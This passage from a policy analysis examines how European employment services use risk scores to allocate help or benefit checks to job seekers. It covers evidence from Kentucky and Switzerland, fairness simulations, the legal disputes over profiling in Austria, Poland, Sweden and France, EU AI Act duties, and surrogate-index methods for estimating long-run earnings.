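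Predictions of risk also have a practical advantage, because a service can check them against what happens to each person, while nobody observes an individual's benefit. Estimates of benefit are therefore easier to get wrong, and a service that relies on them may turn away people in obvious need because of a statistical error. Ana's two points also apply only to one particular course. They may be a reason to find something that works better for her, such as childcare or a wage subsidy, which she will not get if the service has stopped looking at her case.

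The strength of these arguments depends on what the service is rationing. A first phone call is cheap and may reveal what a person needs, so it makes sense to call the people at highest risk first. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues have this kind of screening in mind when they judge a model by how many of the worst-off it finds and treat selecting someone who turns out not to need help as harmless. But Ana gains little from having first claim on an expensive course that does almost nothing for her, so even a service that puts the worst-off first needs to know what helps them.

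### A lottery among people with the same score

Kentucky's system provides a direct test of whether people with higher scores gain more. From 1994, the state gave each person claiming unemployment benefits a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant the model predicted they would use 95–100% of their entitlement, 19 meant 90–95%, and so on. Federal rules barred the use of sex, age, race, ethnicity and veteran status in the model. Each office required people to attend employment services, starting with the highest scores and working down until it ran out of places.

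An office often had too few places for everyone with the last score it reached, so it chose among them by lottery. If ten people had a score of 11 and seven places remained, seven got a letter requiring them to take part. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) compared people who got the letter with those who did not, across 286 such lotteries covering 1,981 people.

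People who had to take part drew benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks and earned $1,054 more over the following year. They also received $143 less in benefits, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The 2.2-week estimate is probably too high, because $143 is less than one week of the average benefit, and some later weeks of benefits seem to be missing from the records of people who left and came back. Even so, the programme saved the agency more than it cost, which was about $12 per person, or $22 with start-up costs.

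The published article, *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?* (2003), attributes most of the effect to people who stopped claiming early, before they had received any service. About 13% of the people who got the letter stopped claiming after the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the others. Many people apparently went back to work to avoid the services, so calling the effect Kentucky measured a "benefit from help" overstates what the services did.

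The table shows how the effects varied with the score.

| Score | Weeks on benefits | Benefits received | Earnings in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–13 | −2.2 | −$270 | +$940 |
| 14–15 | −1.9 | −$14 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | −3.1 | −$466 | +$4,176 |
| 17–19 | −1.9 | +$182 | +$690 |

The effects did not rise steadily with the score. People with the highest scores gained about as much as people with the lowest, and the agency saved no money on them. Black and colleagues concluded that expected time on benefits was a doubtful basis for deciding who should take part.

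However, the experiment is too small to rule out a substantial rise in the earnings effect with the score. The difference in effects between the highest and lowest groups has a 95% interval from about −$3,400 to +$2,900. Offices also ran out of places at different scores, so some of the differences in the table may be due to differences between offices. The lotteries included nobody with a score below 6 or a score of 20.

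A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers ranked the people in each of the two groups by time on benefits and compared those at the same rank. The requirement made the most difference for people in the middle. It did little for those who would otherwise have used up all or nearly all of their benefits, who were the people the model was meant to identify. This comparison assumes that the requirement did not change how people ranked, which nobody can check.

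In Kentucky, people who had to take part were 6 percentage points more likely to return to benefits after a spell of work, and those who left benefits early earned less than people in the comparison group who left equally early. But total earnings were no lower in any of the six quarters the researchers followed, so the requirement seems to have led to some less secure jobs without a lasting loss of pay.

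### When people at high risk do gain more

In Switzerland, job-search courses worked better, or at least did less harm, for people with poor job prospects. In *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017) studied 85,198 people who became unemployed in 2003, of whom 12,998 attended a course. The courses lasted about three weeks and taught skills such as résumé writing. Participants worked 0.8 months less over the next six months than comparable people who did not attend, and 1.1 months less over the next year. By the third year there was no difference.

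Unskilled workers lost about eight fewer days of employment than everyone else over the first six months, probably because lock-in, the drop in job search during a course, does little harm to someone who would have stayed unemployed anyway. The courses also worked better for foreigners, who may have fewer informal contacts to help them find jobs. Yet caseworkers tended to send people with good work records, who stood to lose the most employment by attending.

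Knaus and colleagues compared participants with similar non-participants rather than running a randomized trial. They used unusually detailed records, which included caseworkers' ratings of their clients. With 1,268 candidate traits and combinations of traits, some would seem to matter by chance. Even with just 50 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. To guard against this, they used half of the data to choose which traits to look at and the other half to measure how much those traits mattered, then averaged the results over 30 random splits.

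They found that simple rules for choosing participants could improve on caseworkers' choices at almost no extra cost. But nearly all of the variation in the course's effects was in the first six months, and most participants spent less time in work because of it. A service that used these estimates would mainly learn whom to spare from the course, and little about whose career it improves, because by the third year the effects hardly differed between people.

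Evidence from other countries also suggests that caseworkers could assign people to programmes better. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, applied similar methods to training in Belgium, using data from the Flemish employment service. Zezulka and Genin cite this study, along with Swiss and German ones, as evidence that programme effects vary widely between people and that existing assignment is about as good as random.

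### Choosing programmes by their estimated effects

A service with several programmes can predict each person's outcome under each programme and under no programme, then choose the option with the best predicted outcome. In symbols, it picks the option d with the highest E[Y(d) | X], the average outcome Y that people with traits X would have under d. Economists often call this targeting, as distinct from profiling, which predicts only the outcome without a programme.

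Choosing the programme with the highest estimated effect for each person tends to overstate the gains from targeting. Suppose six programmes all have no effect on a person, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The programme with the highest estimate will then appear to help by about 3.8 points on average, only because its error is the highest of the six. A service should therefore measure the gains from targeting on data that were not used to make the estimates, ideally by randomizing who gets the targeted choice.

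Researchers in Michigan compared targeted referrals with random ones among welfare recipients. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) report in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* that targeting improved employment cost-effectively. Their own trial, in Switzerland, was larger, and its results were much less encouraging.

In 2005 the Swiss government tried out a targeting system in 21 employment offices. The researchers had estimated programme effects from the records of 460,442 people. Every two weeks the system predicted how many months of stable work each job seeker would have over the next year under each type of programme. "Stable" meant a job lasting at least three months. Behncke and colleagues give this example of what a caseworker might see for one client:

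| Programme | Expected months of stable work in the next 12 |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills | 6.1 |
| Further training | 5.7 |
| Language skills | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The system marked the statistically best options, here the first two, and left the choice to the caseworker. The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to it and compared them with 137 who had none.

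Caseworkers with access to the predictions looked at them for only 37% of their clients, and about one in seven never looked at any. They chose the top-rated option for 12% of clients, the same share as caseworkers who couldn't see the ratings. Access had no clear effect on employment. Because caseworkers didn't act on the predictions, the trial can't show whether following them would have helped anyone.

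Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more than the system's, or saw the system as a threat to their autonomy. Fear of losing autonomy had already helped to stop a similar Canadian system before it was used. But some caseworkers may have had a better reason to disregard the system. In a survey, 35% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was a lasting return to work, about 40% said it was to improve the client's personal situation, and only 25% chose a quick return to work, which Swiss law emphasizes. The system counted months of work over a single year, which may be too short for a long course to make up for lock-in. A caseworker who cared about her clients' next five years could reasonably have disregarded a low rating for a long course.

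The researchers suggest paying caseworkers to follow the predictions during a pilot, so that an evaluation can measure whether the predictions work. Making the payments permanent would be a poor policy if the predictions leave out things that caseworkers know, such as a client's motivation or a family crisis.

### Fair predictions and fair outcomes

The gap between risk and benefit also affects fairness. Machine learning researchers often require a model's predictions to meet a fairness condition. Statistical parity requires scores to have the same distribution for men and women. Equal opportunity requires the model to correctly identify the same share of women who will become long-term unemployed as of men who will. Zezulka and Genin asked how such conditions would affect actual unemployment.

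They used Swiss records from 2003, in which 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. They estimated how six kinds of programme affected each person, then simulated different rules for assigning the existing places. One rule gave priority to people at the highest risk, as in Flanders. Another, modelled on the Austrian plan, gave priority to people in the middle of the risk range. In the simulations, each person got either a random available programme or the one with the best estimated effect.

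In the table, people get the programme with the best estimated effect. The last three columns show the share of people who become long-term unemployed and the gap in percentage points.

| Rule | Places | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | Existing number | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Highest risk first, with equal opportunity | Existing number | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Highest risk first | Five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
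| Highest risk first, with equal opportunity | Five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Requiring equal opportunity widened the gap between women and men. Women had higher scores on average because their actual risk was higher. The requirement moved their scores closer to men's, so women got fewer places in the effective programmes. With five times as many places, the requirement left women 1.1 points worse off and men 1.0 points better off, so it mostly moved the benefit from women to men.

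Whether a prediction is fair depends on what the service does with it, so fairness conditions do not always backfire. If a high score led to less help, as it would for some people under the Austrian plan, lowering women's scores could get them more help.

The simulation also tests the usual argument for putting the middle group first, which is that people with very poor prospects gain too little to justify the cost. Overall long-term unemployment was 38.6% whether the service started with the people at highest risk or with the middle group, and the gender gap was slightly smaller when it started with those at highest risk. The choice of programme mattered more. Choosing the programme with the best estimated effect, instead of a random one, lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many. Vocational and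 computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average, while job-search courses and employment programmes raised it by about 2 to 3 points.

These figures are probably optimistic. Zezulka and Genin did not allow for errors in the estimated effects, so some of the gain from picking the best programme may be the kind of luck described above. They also assumed that programmes would work just as well at five times the size, which ignores displacement. Their estimates also depend on the records including everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work.

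### Better predictions or more places

A service with some extra money can improve its predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with a ratio:

(gain from serving more people) / (gain from better predictions)

The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the service reaches. The ratio divides the gain from serving a slightly larger share of job seekers, such as one percentage point more, by the gain from raising R², the share of variation the model explains, by the same amount. If the ratio is 2, serving more people is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as raising R².

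In a model with normally distributed outcomes, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 under three conditions: R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group the service wants to reach makes up between 3% and 50% of job seekers, and the service has no more places than there are people in that group. Most real systems fall roughly within these limits. Better prediction is worth more when a service has almost no information or when its predictions are nearly perfect.

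The German data show a similar pattern. Selecting 10% of job seekers found 28% of the future long-term unemployed, and selecting 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, the service would have to select about 40%. Replacing the full model with a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the share found by only 1–8%. A caseworker can explain such a tree to a client, but the full model is hard to explain.

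The ratio compares improvements measured in different units, so it can't settle a budget unless the cost of each is known. Adding a percentage point of capacity requires staff for every new group of job seekers, while a better model might need only a one-time link between two databases. The measure also counts the people the service finds, whether or not it helps them. If the service finds 100 more people like Ana and sends them on her course, it prevents two cases of long unemployment, compared with fifteen for 100 people like Ben. Learning who gains from which programme could therefore be worth more than adding capacity or improving the model.

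*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to real data without assuming normal distributions. Using newer German records, the researchers added five groups of inputs one at a time. Past contact with the employment agency provided nearly all of the useful information, so a simple rule based on someone's unemployment history might find people at risk almost as well as a complex model. The researchers leave open whether interviews or questionnaires would add more.

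In their other case, a simulated cash transfer programme in Ethiopia, the best split of the budget between surveys and transfers depended on the objective. A household survey cost $13 and a transfer $100. When the researchers counted the number of poor households reached, a programme with survey data on 20% of households and money for transfers to 5% was dividing its budget well. When they gave more weight to money that reached the very poorest, the same programme should have spent more on surveys and less on transfers. Their German analysis only counted how many future long-term unemployed people the service reached, so it does not show how the best split would change if the objective were how much the help improved those people's lives.

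## The disputes over profiling in Austria, Poland, Sweden and France

An accurate risk score can still be a poor guide to who should get help. This problem recurred in Europe's best-known disputes over profiling, but most of the legal arguments were about privacy, bias and secrecy. An agency could follow every privacy rule and still direct help to the wrong people, or break the law while pursuing a sensible aim.

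| Country | What the system estimates | What follows from the score | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Chance of a set number of days in work | Access to expensive help, mainly for the middle group | Lawful under a 2025 judgment, data deleted |
| Poland | "Distance" from the labour market and readiness to work | Which programmes a person can enter | Abolished in 2019 |
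| Sweden | Chance of finding work | Referral to Rusta och matcha | In use, under inspection |
| France | Whether a checker would find too little job search | Priority for a check, which can end in a sanction | On trial |

### Austria's two predictions

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing its profiling system in 2016 and planned to require advisers to use it from January 2021. Its official name was AMAS, but most Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. The country's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists ten inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation group, earlier career, the regional labour market and time since registration. The model did not use motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

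Its designers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, published the two outcomes it predicted in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018):

- **Short term:** at least 90 days of unsubsidized work within seven months. People with a chance of 66% or more went into the high group.
- **Long term:** at least 180 days of unsubsidized work within two years. People with a chance below 25% went into the low group.

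Everyone else went into the middle group. A two-week job is too short to meet either threshold, but the outcomes don't measure pay or how well a job suits the worker. A hotel worker with two three-month winter contracts would roughly meet the long-term threshold.

The AMS planned to concentrate expensive help, such as training, on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work without much help, and planned cheaper counselling and support for those in the low group. It argued that this was better value for money, because a course is wasted on someone who will soon have a job anyway and may not be enough for someone with several serious obstacles.

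The main criticism of this objective is that the AMS would have sorted people by their prospects, when its argument depended on how much they would gain from support. Someone with a 24% long-term chance and someone with a 26% chance would have faced different offers, although the score was no evidence that a course would help the second person more. In Zezulka and Genin's simulation on Swiss records, starting with the middle group reduced long-term unemployment no more than starting with the people at highest risk.

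The sorting could also have been self-reinforcing. If the low-scoring group got less effective help, fewer of its members would find work, and a model retrained on their records would give similar people even lower scores.

### Sex, citizenship and the model's errors

The public argument was mostly about discrimination. One published version of the short-term formula deducted 0.14 for being a woman, a further 0.15 for care duties (counted only for women), 0.05 for citizenship of a country outside the EU and 0.70 for being 50 or older. These deductions are in log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p.

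If a man had a 68% chance in the short-term model, a woman with otherwise identical entries would have a 65% chance, or 61% if she also had care duties. He would be in the high group and she would be in the middle one, so the deduction would get her more help. Near the lower cut-off, it could get her less. If the long-term formula made the same deduction of 0.14, a man at 26% would stay in the middle group, while the matching woman would have 23% and fall into the low one.

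The AMS replied that the deductions reflected the labour market as it was, and that leaving sex out would hide a real disadvantage. That is a fair defence of the prediction, but it doesn't settle how the agency should use it. A woman whom employers treat unfairly has a strong claim to help, yet near the lower cut-off she would have lost access to it because of that disadvantage.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the model for fairness using data on young job seekers in Vienna, and found that it would have put more than 30% of them in the wrong group. The AMS had put the model's accuracy at 80–85%, but for all job seekers.

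The study also found that the model wrongly put women in the high group too often, so they would have missed out on help they needed. Most critics had expected a different gender bias. A formula can lower women's scores and still overestimate their chances if the deduction is smaller than their real disadvantage in the group under study.

Most standard methods for reducing bias made the model fairer without making it less accurate, so the AMS could probably have fixed much of this fault. The results may not apply to older people or other regions.

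### Five years in the Austrian courts

The data protection authority banned the system on 16 August 2020, with effect from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the authority gave two main reasons.

The authority's first objection was that the law described the agency's tasks only in general terms. It argued that profiling creates new information about a person, so a statute has to provide for it explicitly. Its second objection was based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. AMS guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought that internal guidelines offered no enforceable protection and that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

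The federal administrative court sided with the AMS on 18 December 2020. It found that the law already allowed the agency to use these data to assess people's chances, and that the score added no new information because a human assessor weighs the same facts. Advisers had to discuss the result with the job seeker and record any disagreement. The authority had warned that short appointments would lead advisers to accept scores routinely, but the court treated that as a question about how the AMS supervised its staff, which was outside the case.

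The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment on 21 December 2023. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. After that ruling, having a human sign off on the result was no longer enough, and the case depended on how much advisers would rely on the score in practice.

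On 1 September 2025 the federal administrative court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use other information to overrule the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary one.

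Eurofound describes the judgment as supporting the "continued use" of the tool. The judgment allows the AMS to run the system, but the agency had already deleted the data and would have to rebuild it. After five years of litigation, the objection to the tool's objective was also no closer to being resolved than in 2020, because the case was about legal authority and human control. The judges had no reason to ask whether training helped the middle group more.

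### Poland's three profiles

Poland's Ministry of Labour introduced profiling in 2014 with a points system instead of a model fitted to past cases. Clerks filled in a computerized questionnaire of 24 items on a person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work, and the software assigned one of three profiles:

- **Profile I:** people who were ready for work and needed little beyond job offers
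- **Profile II:** people who could get most of the usual help, including training and subsidized work
- **Profile III:** people with serious obstacles or little apparent wish to work, who could enter only a few special programmes

The ministry wanted offices to tailor their help and spend money where it would bring results. Critics objected to the objective for much the same reasons as in Austria, but the consequences were harsher because the law limited what an office could offer people in each profile. About a third of registered people were in profile III, and many of them had little access to the training that might have got them out of it.

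*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, also objected that people did not know how their answers were turned into points and had no proper way to appeal. Clerks could change a profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Some of the unchanged profiles were surely correct, but a rate that low is a reason to be cautious about relying on human oversight. In the Swiss targeting trial, by contrast, caseworkers mostly ignored the predictions. How staff treat a score seems to depend on their time, their incentives and whether they have to justify disagreeing with it, so permission to overrule it is weak evidence of what they do.

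Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that parliament, not the ministry, had to define the data that employment offices could collect for profiling. The state audit office had also found that profiling did little to improve help for the unemployed. Parliament abolished the scheme in 2019. Of the four disputes, this is the only one in which doubts about whether profiling worked seem to have helped end it.

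### Sweden's screening tool for Rusta och matcha

The Swedish dispute is about the score that caseworkers use when they refer people to Rusta och matcha and that also affects how much providers are paid. People scored as too close to work or too far from it generally get other help from Arbetsförmedlingen.

Arbetsförmedlingen presents the tool as support for a caseworker's judgement. It has a reasonable case for using one, because without a common tool, two people with the same history could get different answers from different offices. Sweden also had better evidence on its objective than the other three countries, thanks to the lottery among people near the cut-offs. The lottery showed no gain from the programme, so moving a cut-off slightly would probably have changed little for these people.

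The recent objections are about secrecy and discrimination. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the Public Sector*, had already criticized the agency for using a neural network whose assessments staff and job seekers could not easily interpret. In autumn 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported on a 37-year-old woman whom the tool had profiled. According to Lund (2026), in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, the newspaper's reporting suggested that the tool, known as "the black box", discriminates against job seekers, and lawyers and agency caseworkers criticized it. These are allegations, and a difference in scores between groups would not by itself prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in their chances of finding work. An investigator would need to compare the tool's errors between the groups, as Achterhold and colleagues did for Austria.

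The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, announced an inspection on 5 November 2026 after tips and media reports. "We will examine how the AI system works," head of unit Linn Sandmark said in the press release, adding that IMY would also examine how the agency informs job seekers about the use of their data. She said that people need to understand this when AI is used in matters that greatly affect their lives, such as starting work or studying. Lund adds that IMY will examine whether the system also makes automated decisions, the question that the Austrian courts considered. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), IMY aims to find out whether the agency is breaking the law and whether unemployed people were told about the tool.

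IMY planned to start with a visit to the agency in late November. It does not seem to have published any findings by early December.

A separate investigation by Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman (JO) gives some reason to doubt how well Arbetsförmedlingen explains its decisions. In June 2026, JO (2026) ruled on a complaint from a man who learned in May 2025 that the agency had withdrawn his place in a programme in April. The agency's decision said "sent separately" where it should have given reasons. JO found that the agency's way of working limited its ability to meet its duty to give reasons. In a second decision, JO (2026) examined the agency's practice of keeping an internal version of some decisions alongside the version it sends to the person concerned. Neither decision is about the profiling tool, but a job seeker who can't get the reasons for an ordinary decision is unlikely to get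 a good explanation of a neural network's output.

IMY's inspections can lead an agency to stop using a model. In June 2025, IMY began looking into a fraud-detection model at Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, after journalists reported that it flagged some groups disproportionately. The agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Arbetsförmedlingen's tool selects people for coaching instead of investigation, but wrongly leaving someone out can still harm them if the help is useful.

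### France's algorithm for choosing whom to check

The French system is aimed at enforcement. France Travail requires job seekers to look for work actively, and anyone who doesn't can lose benefits or be struck off the register. A document the agency presented to its AI ethics committee in December 2025 describes an algorithm that picks out files for closer examination. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and Radio France's investigative unit published the document on 20 July 2026.

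Jonniaux (2026), in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*, reports that the agency trained the model on 60,000 past checks that its staff had labelled "suspect" or "not suspect". The model uses 26 variables. According to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026), they include education, time since registration, declared activities, past breaches of the rules, whether a person has put a CV online, and whether she is looking for work in an occupation short of workers.

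France Travail has tried its AI profiling model on 7,000 files, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026). The trial covers people who left their last job by *rupture conventionnelle*, a termination agreed between worker and employer that still entitles the worker to benefits. The agency, which has more than six million people registered, wants to extend the model to other groups and send its checkers a targeted list every month.

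Olcina (2026) reports in *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler* that France Travail defends the tool as a way to remove preconceptions by selecting files on objective criteria. The tool also does not impose sanctions. Both points have some merit. People choosing files by intuition can be biased too, and a well-aimed check spares someone who is already searching hard. But whether better targeting spares these people depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. The number of checks rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 944,000 in 2025, and the government's target for 2027 is 1.5 million. With a fixed target, better selection changes who is checked but does not reduce the number of people checked.

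#### What the labels measure

The training labels are the weakest part of the design. In a check, an adviser looks at what the job seeker did to find work, usually over the three months before the check began. If the file isn't enough to decide the case, the adviser sends a questionnaire and arranges a telephone interview (France Travail, 2024).

A "suspect" label therefore means that a staff member found too little evidence of job search in a short period. Someone who searches hard but keeps poor records, or who applies through friends and former colleagues, can look much like someone who isn't searching, as can someone who was ill or discouraged for those three months. The label does not measure fraud or whether a check would help the person find a job.

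The label may also depend on who carried out the check. In the parliamentary question *Prévenir les abus des ruptures conventionnelles*, Lingemann cites France Travail figures showing that, among people who had registered after an agreed termination, 21% were sanctioned for insufficient job search nationally and 32% in Île-de-France, the region around Paris. Job seekers there may search less, but a report from the Assemblée nationale also notes regional differences in how staff apply the new sanctions.

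Suppose 20% of people in each of two regions search too little, but strict checkers in one region label 30% as suspect and lenient checkers in the other label 15%. A model whose inputs differ between the regions, such as the share of people looking in shortage occupations, will partly predict how strict the checkers were. It would then direct more checks at people who resemble those in the strict region, although job search was the same in both. The agency could measure how much checkers differ by having two teams label the same files without seeing each other's answers.

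The 60,000 people may not be typical either. La Quadrature du Net notes that France Travail picks some people for checks at random and others because they belong to a targeted group. Labels from targeted groups reflect how those groups behave, so the model may be unreliable for everybody else. Past breaches are a particularly problematic input, because people whom the agency checks more often have more chances to be found in breach.

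Pillon, Sigalo Santos and Vivès (2024) conclude in *Contrôler les chômeur·ses pour atteindre le plein emploi ?* that most people France Travail checks are looking for work. They have studied the staff who carry out the checks since late 2020. By France Travail's own count, 83% of the checks completed in 2023 either confirmed that the person was searching or got her searching again. That figure combines two different results. A person who resumed searching after a telephone call is a success for the system, but she could carry either label in the training data.

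Only 47% of the group in the trial were actively searching, according to Lingemann, in two campaigns of checks that covered 15,000 people between July and December 2025. That gives the agency a reason to start with this group, though the figure comes from the same kind of judgement as the labels.

#### Would more checks help job seekers?

Some evidence suggests that checks can benefit job seekers. Realtid's *Tuffare granskning av arbetslösa ger fler jobb* (2026) describes an October 2026 study from IFAU, the Swedish evaluation institute, which found that when caseworkers examined job seekers' activity reports more strictly, people applied for more jobs, found work sooner and earned more. This is the best argument for France Travail's aim. The older Swiss finding was that warnings and benefit cuts lowered later earnings. The results may differ because reading everyone's reports more strictly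 is milder than cutting benefits.

The Swedish study doesn't show that the people most likely to fail a check benefit most from being checked. A high score could go to someone who has let her search slip and may need only a reminder, or to someone with depression who may fail the check, lose her benefits and be no closer to a job. To find out who benefits, France Travail would have to leave a random share of the flagged people unchecked and compare their later work and earnings with those of the people it checked. The Comité scientifique d'évaluation de la loi pour le plein emploi, which evaluates France's 2023 employment law, has put the effects of the new checks and sanctions on its agenda, according to its *Rapport intermédiaire du comité scientifique d'évaluation*.

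The critics' other objections concern secrecy, bias and scale. France Travail refuses to release the source code, so outsiders can't test the model for bias. *Amendement no 708*, proposed by Delaporte, Aviragnet and other Socialist deputies during the debate on the 2023 law, would have made the agency publish its algorithm for checking job seekers, but it failed. In January 2026, France's audit court warned that the agency's use of AI carried high risks for personal data, transparency and bias, according to 24matins. People who knew the model's 26 weights could adjust their files to avoid a check, which justifies withholding the weights from the public but not from an independent auditor.

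France Travail is now preparing a generative AI tool that would read the file of each person selected for a check, summarize it and flag points for attention. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) published a second document, describing this tool, in October. France Travail expects the time saved to help it do 400,000 more checks in 2027 than in 2026, with the same number of staff, and it wants checks to be "systematic" by 2030. La Quadrature du Net takes this to mean that AI would eventually choose people, question them by email or text message and pass on files for sanctions. In its first stage, however, the tool can't start a check or contact anyone.

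If staff rely on the tool's summaries, its errors could also enter the next set of labels. A summary that omits a job application makes a "suspect" label more likely, and a selection model trained on that label would flag similar people.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The GDPR already applies to all of these systems. It gives job seekers a right to know how an agency uses their data. It also limits solely automated decisions, and the Austrian courts and IMY have had to consider those limits.

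The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's preamble mentions protection against loss of employment. A tool that helps to decide who loses unemployment benefits fits that description fairly well, though France Travail could argue that its model only selects files. It is less clear whether a coaching programme is an "essential" service. The Act separately lists recruitment systems, including those that target job advertisements, so some job recommenders may also be high-risk.

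Systems on the list are exempt from the duties if they do only narrow or preparatory work, unless they profile people. Simple statistical models may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some long-established methods, and mention logistic regression in that context. An agency using a formula like Austria's could try to rely on this exclusion, but one using a neural network could not.

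A public agency that builds and uses a high-risk system has to do the following, among other things:

- manage the system's risks, and examine the training data for bias
- document how it works, and keep logs of its use for at least six months
- test that it is accurate enough for its purpose
- assign trained staff who can overrule it and who know the danger of trusting it too much
- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it
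- register it in an EU database
- tell people that it is being used on them, and explain its role in a decision that seriously affects them if they ask

The Act originally had these duties start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Systems already in use before the starting date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Sweden's tool, which dates from 2020, could therefore run for more than three years before all of the duties apply to it. In February 2026 Arbetsförmedlingen (2026) endorsed proposals for the Swedish law that will accompany the Act, saying they left room for both control and innovation.

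These duties address most of the objections about secrecy and some of those about bias, but they do much less about a badly chosen objective. The Act requires a model to be accurate for the purpose the agency declares, so a model that correctly predicts which job seekers a checker would call suspect could pass, even if checking them did nothing for their chances of work. The fundamental rights assessment must describe who could be harmed and how, but the agency does not have to compare the people it selects with similar people it leaves alone.

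## Estimating long-run earnings from early results

It takes years to compare the long-run earnings of people a system helps with those of similar people it doesn't help. A randomized trial that started now and followed people for nine years would produce results in late 2035, and a service has to decide what to run in the meantime.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to get an estimate sooner. A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome from several early outcomes, much as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. It requires two sets of data. Older records follow people for years but don't need to show who took part in a programme. A new experiment shows who got the programme and how they did early on. The method has three steps:

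1. In the older data, fit long-run earnings to early outcomes, such as employment and pay in each of the first few quarters, and to background traits such as age and education.
2. Use the fitted formula to predict long-run earnings for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the programme with the average for people who didn't.

If the formula is linear, the last two steps amount to multiplying the programme's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight and adding up the results. Suppose the older data give this formula, with the employment rate as a fraction and earnings in euros:

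change in predicted yearly earnings = 2,000 × change in employment rate + 8 × change in average monthly earnings

| | Employment rate | Average monthly earnings | Predicted yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | **+8 points** | +€60 | 160 + 480 = +€640 |
| Programme Y | +3 points | **+€110** | 60 + 880 = **+€940** |

A service with an employment target would choose X, and one using the index would choose Y. The index's weights come from what happened to earlier job seekers, so nobody has to guess how many extra jobs are worth a given rise in pay. But the weights are for predicting earnings, so they leave out whatever else a worker values in a job.

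### What has to be true

Let W be 1 for people who get the programme and 0 for the others, S their early outcomes, X their background traits, Y their long-run earnings, and G the dataset they belong to, old or new. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and everything after the bar is held fixed. The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, G = new. Among people with the same background, who gets the programme is unrelated to how they would do with or without it.
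- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, G = new. For people with the same background and early outcomes, having been in the programme makes no further difference to predicted later earnings.
- **Comparability:** G ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same background and early outcomes have the same distribution of later earnings in both datasets.

The older data must also contain people like those in the experiment. The index is then μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X, G = old], and in a simple randomized experiment the programme's long-run effect is

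E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, G = new] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, G = new]

Random assignment guarantees only the first assumption. A service can't test the other two when it needs the answer, because neither dataset records both W and Y for the same person. The service has to rely on tests from older experiments with a long follow-up.

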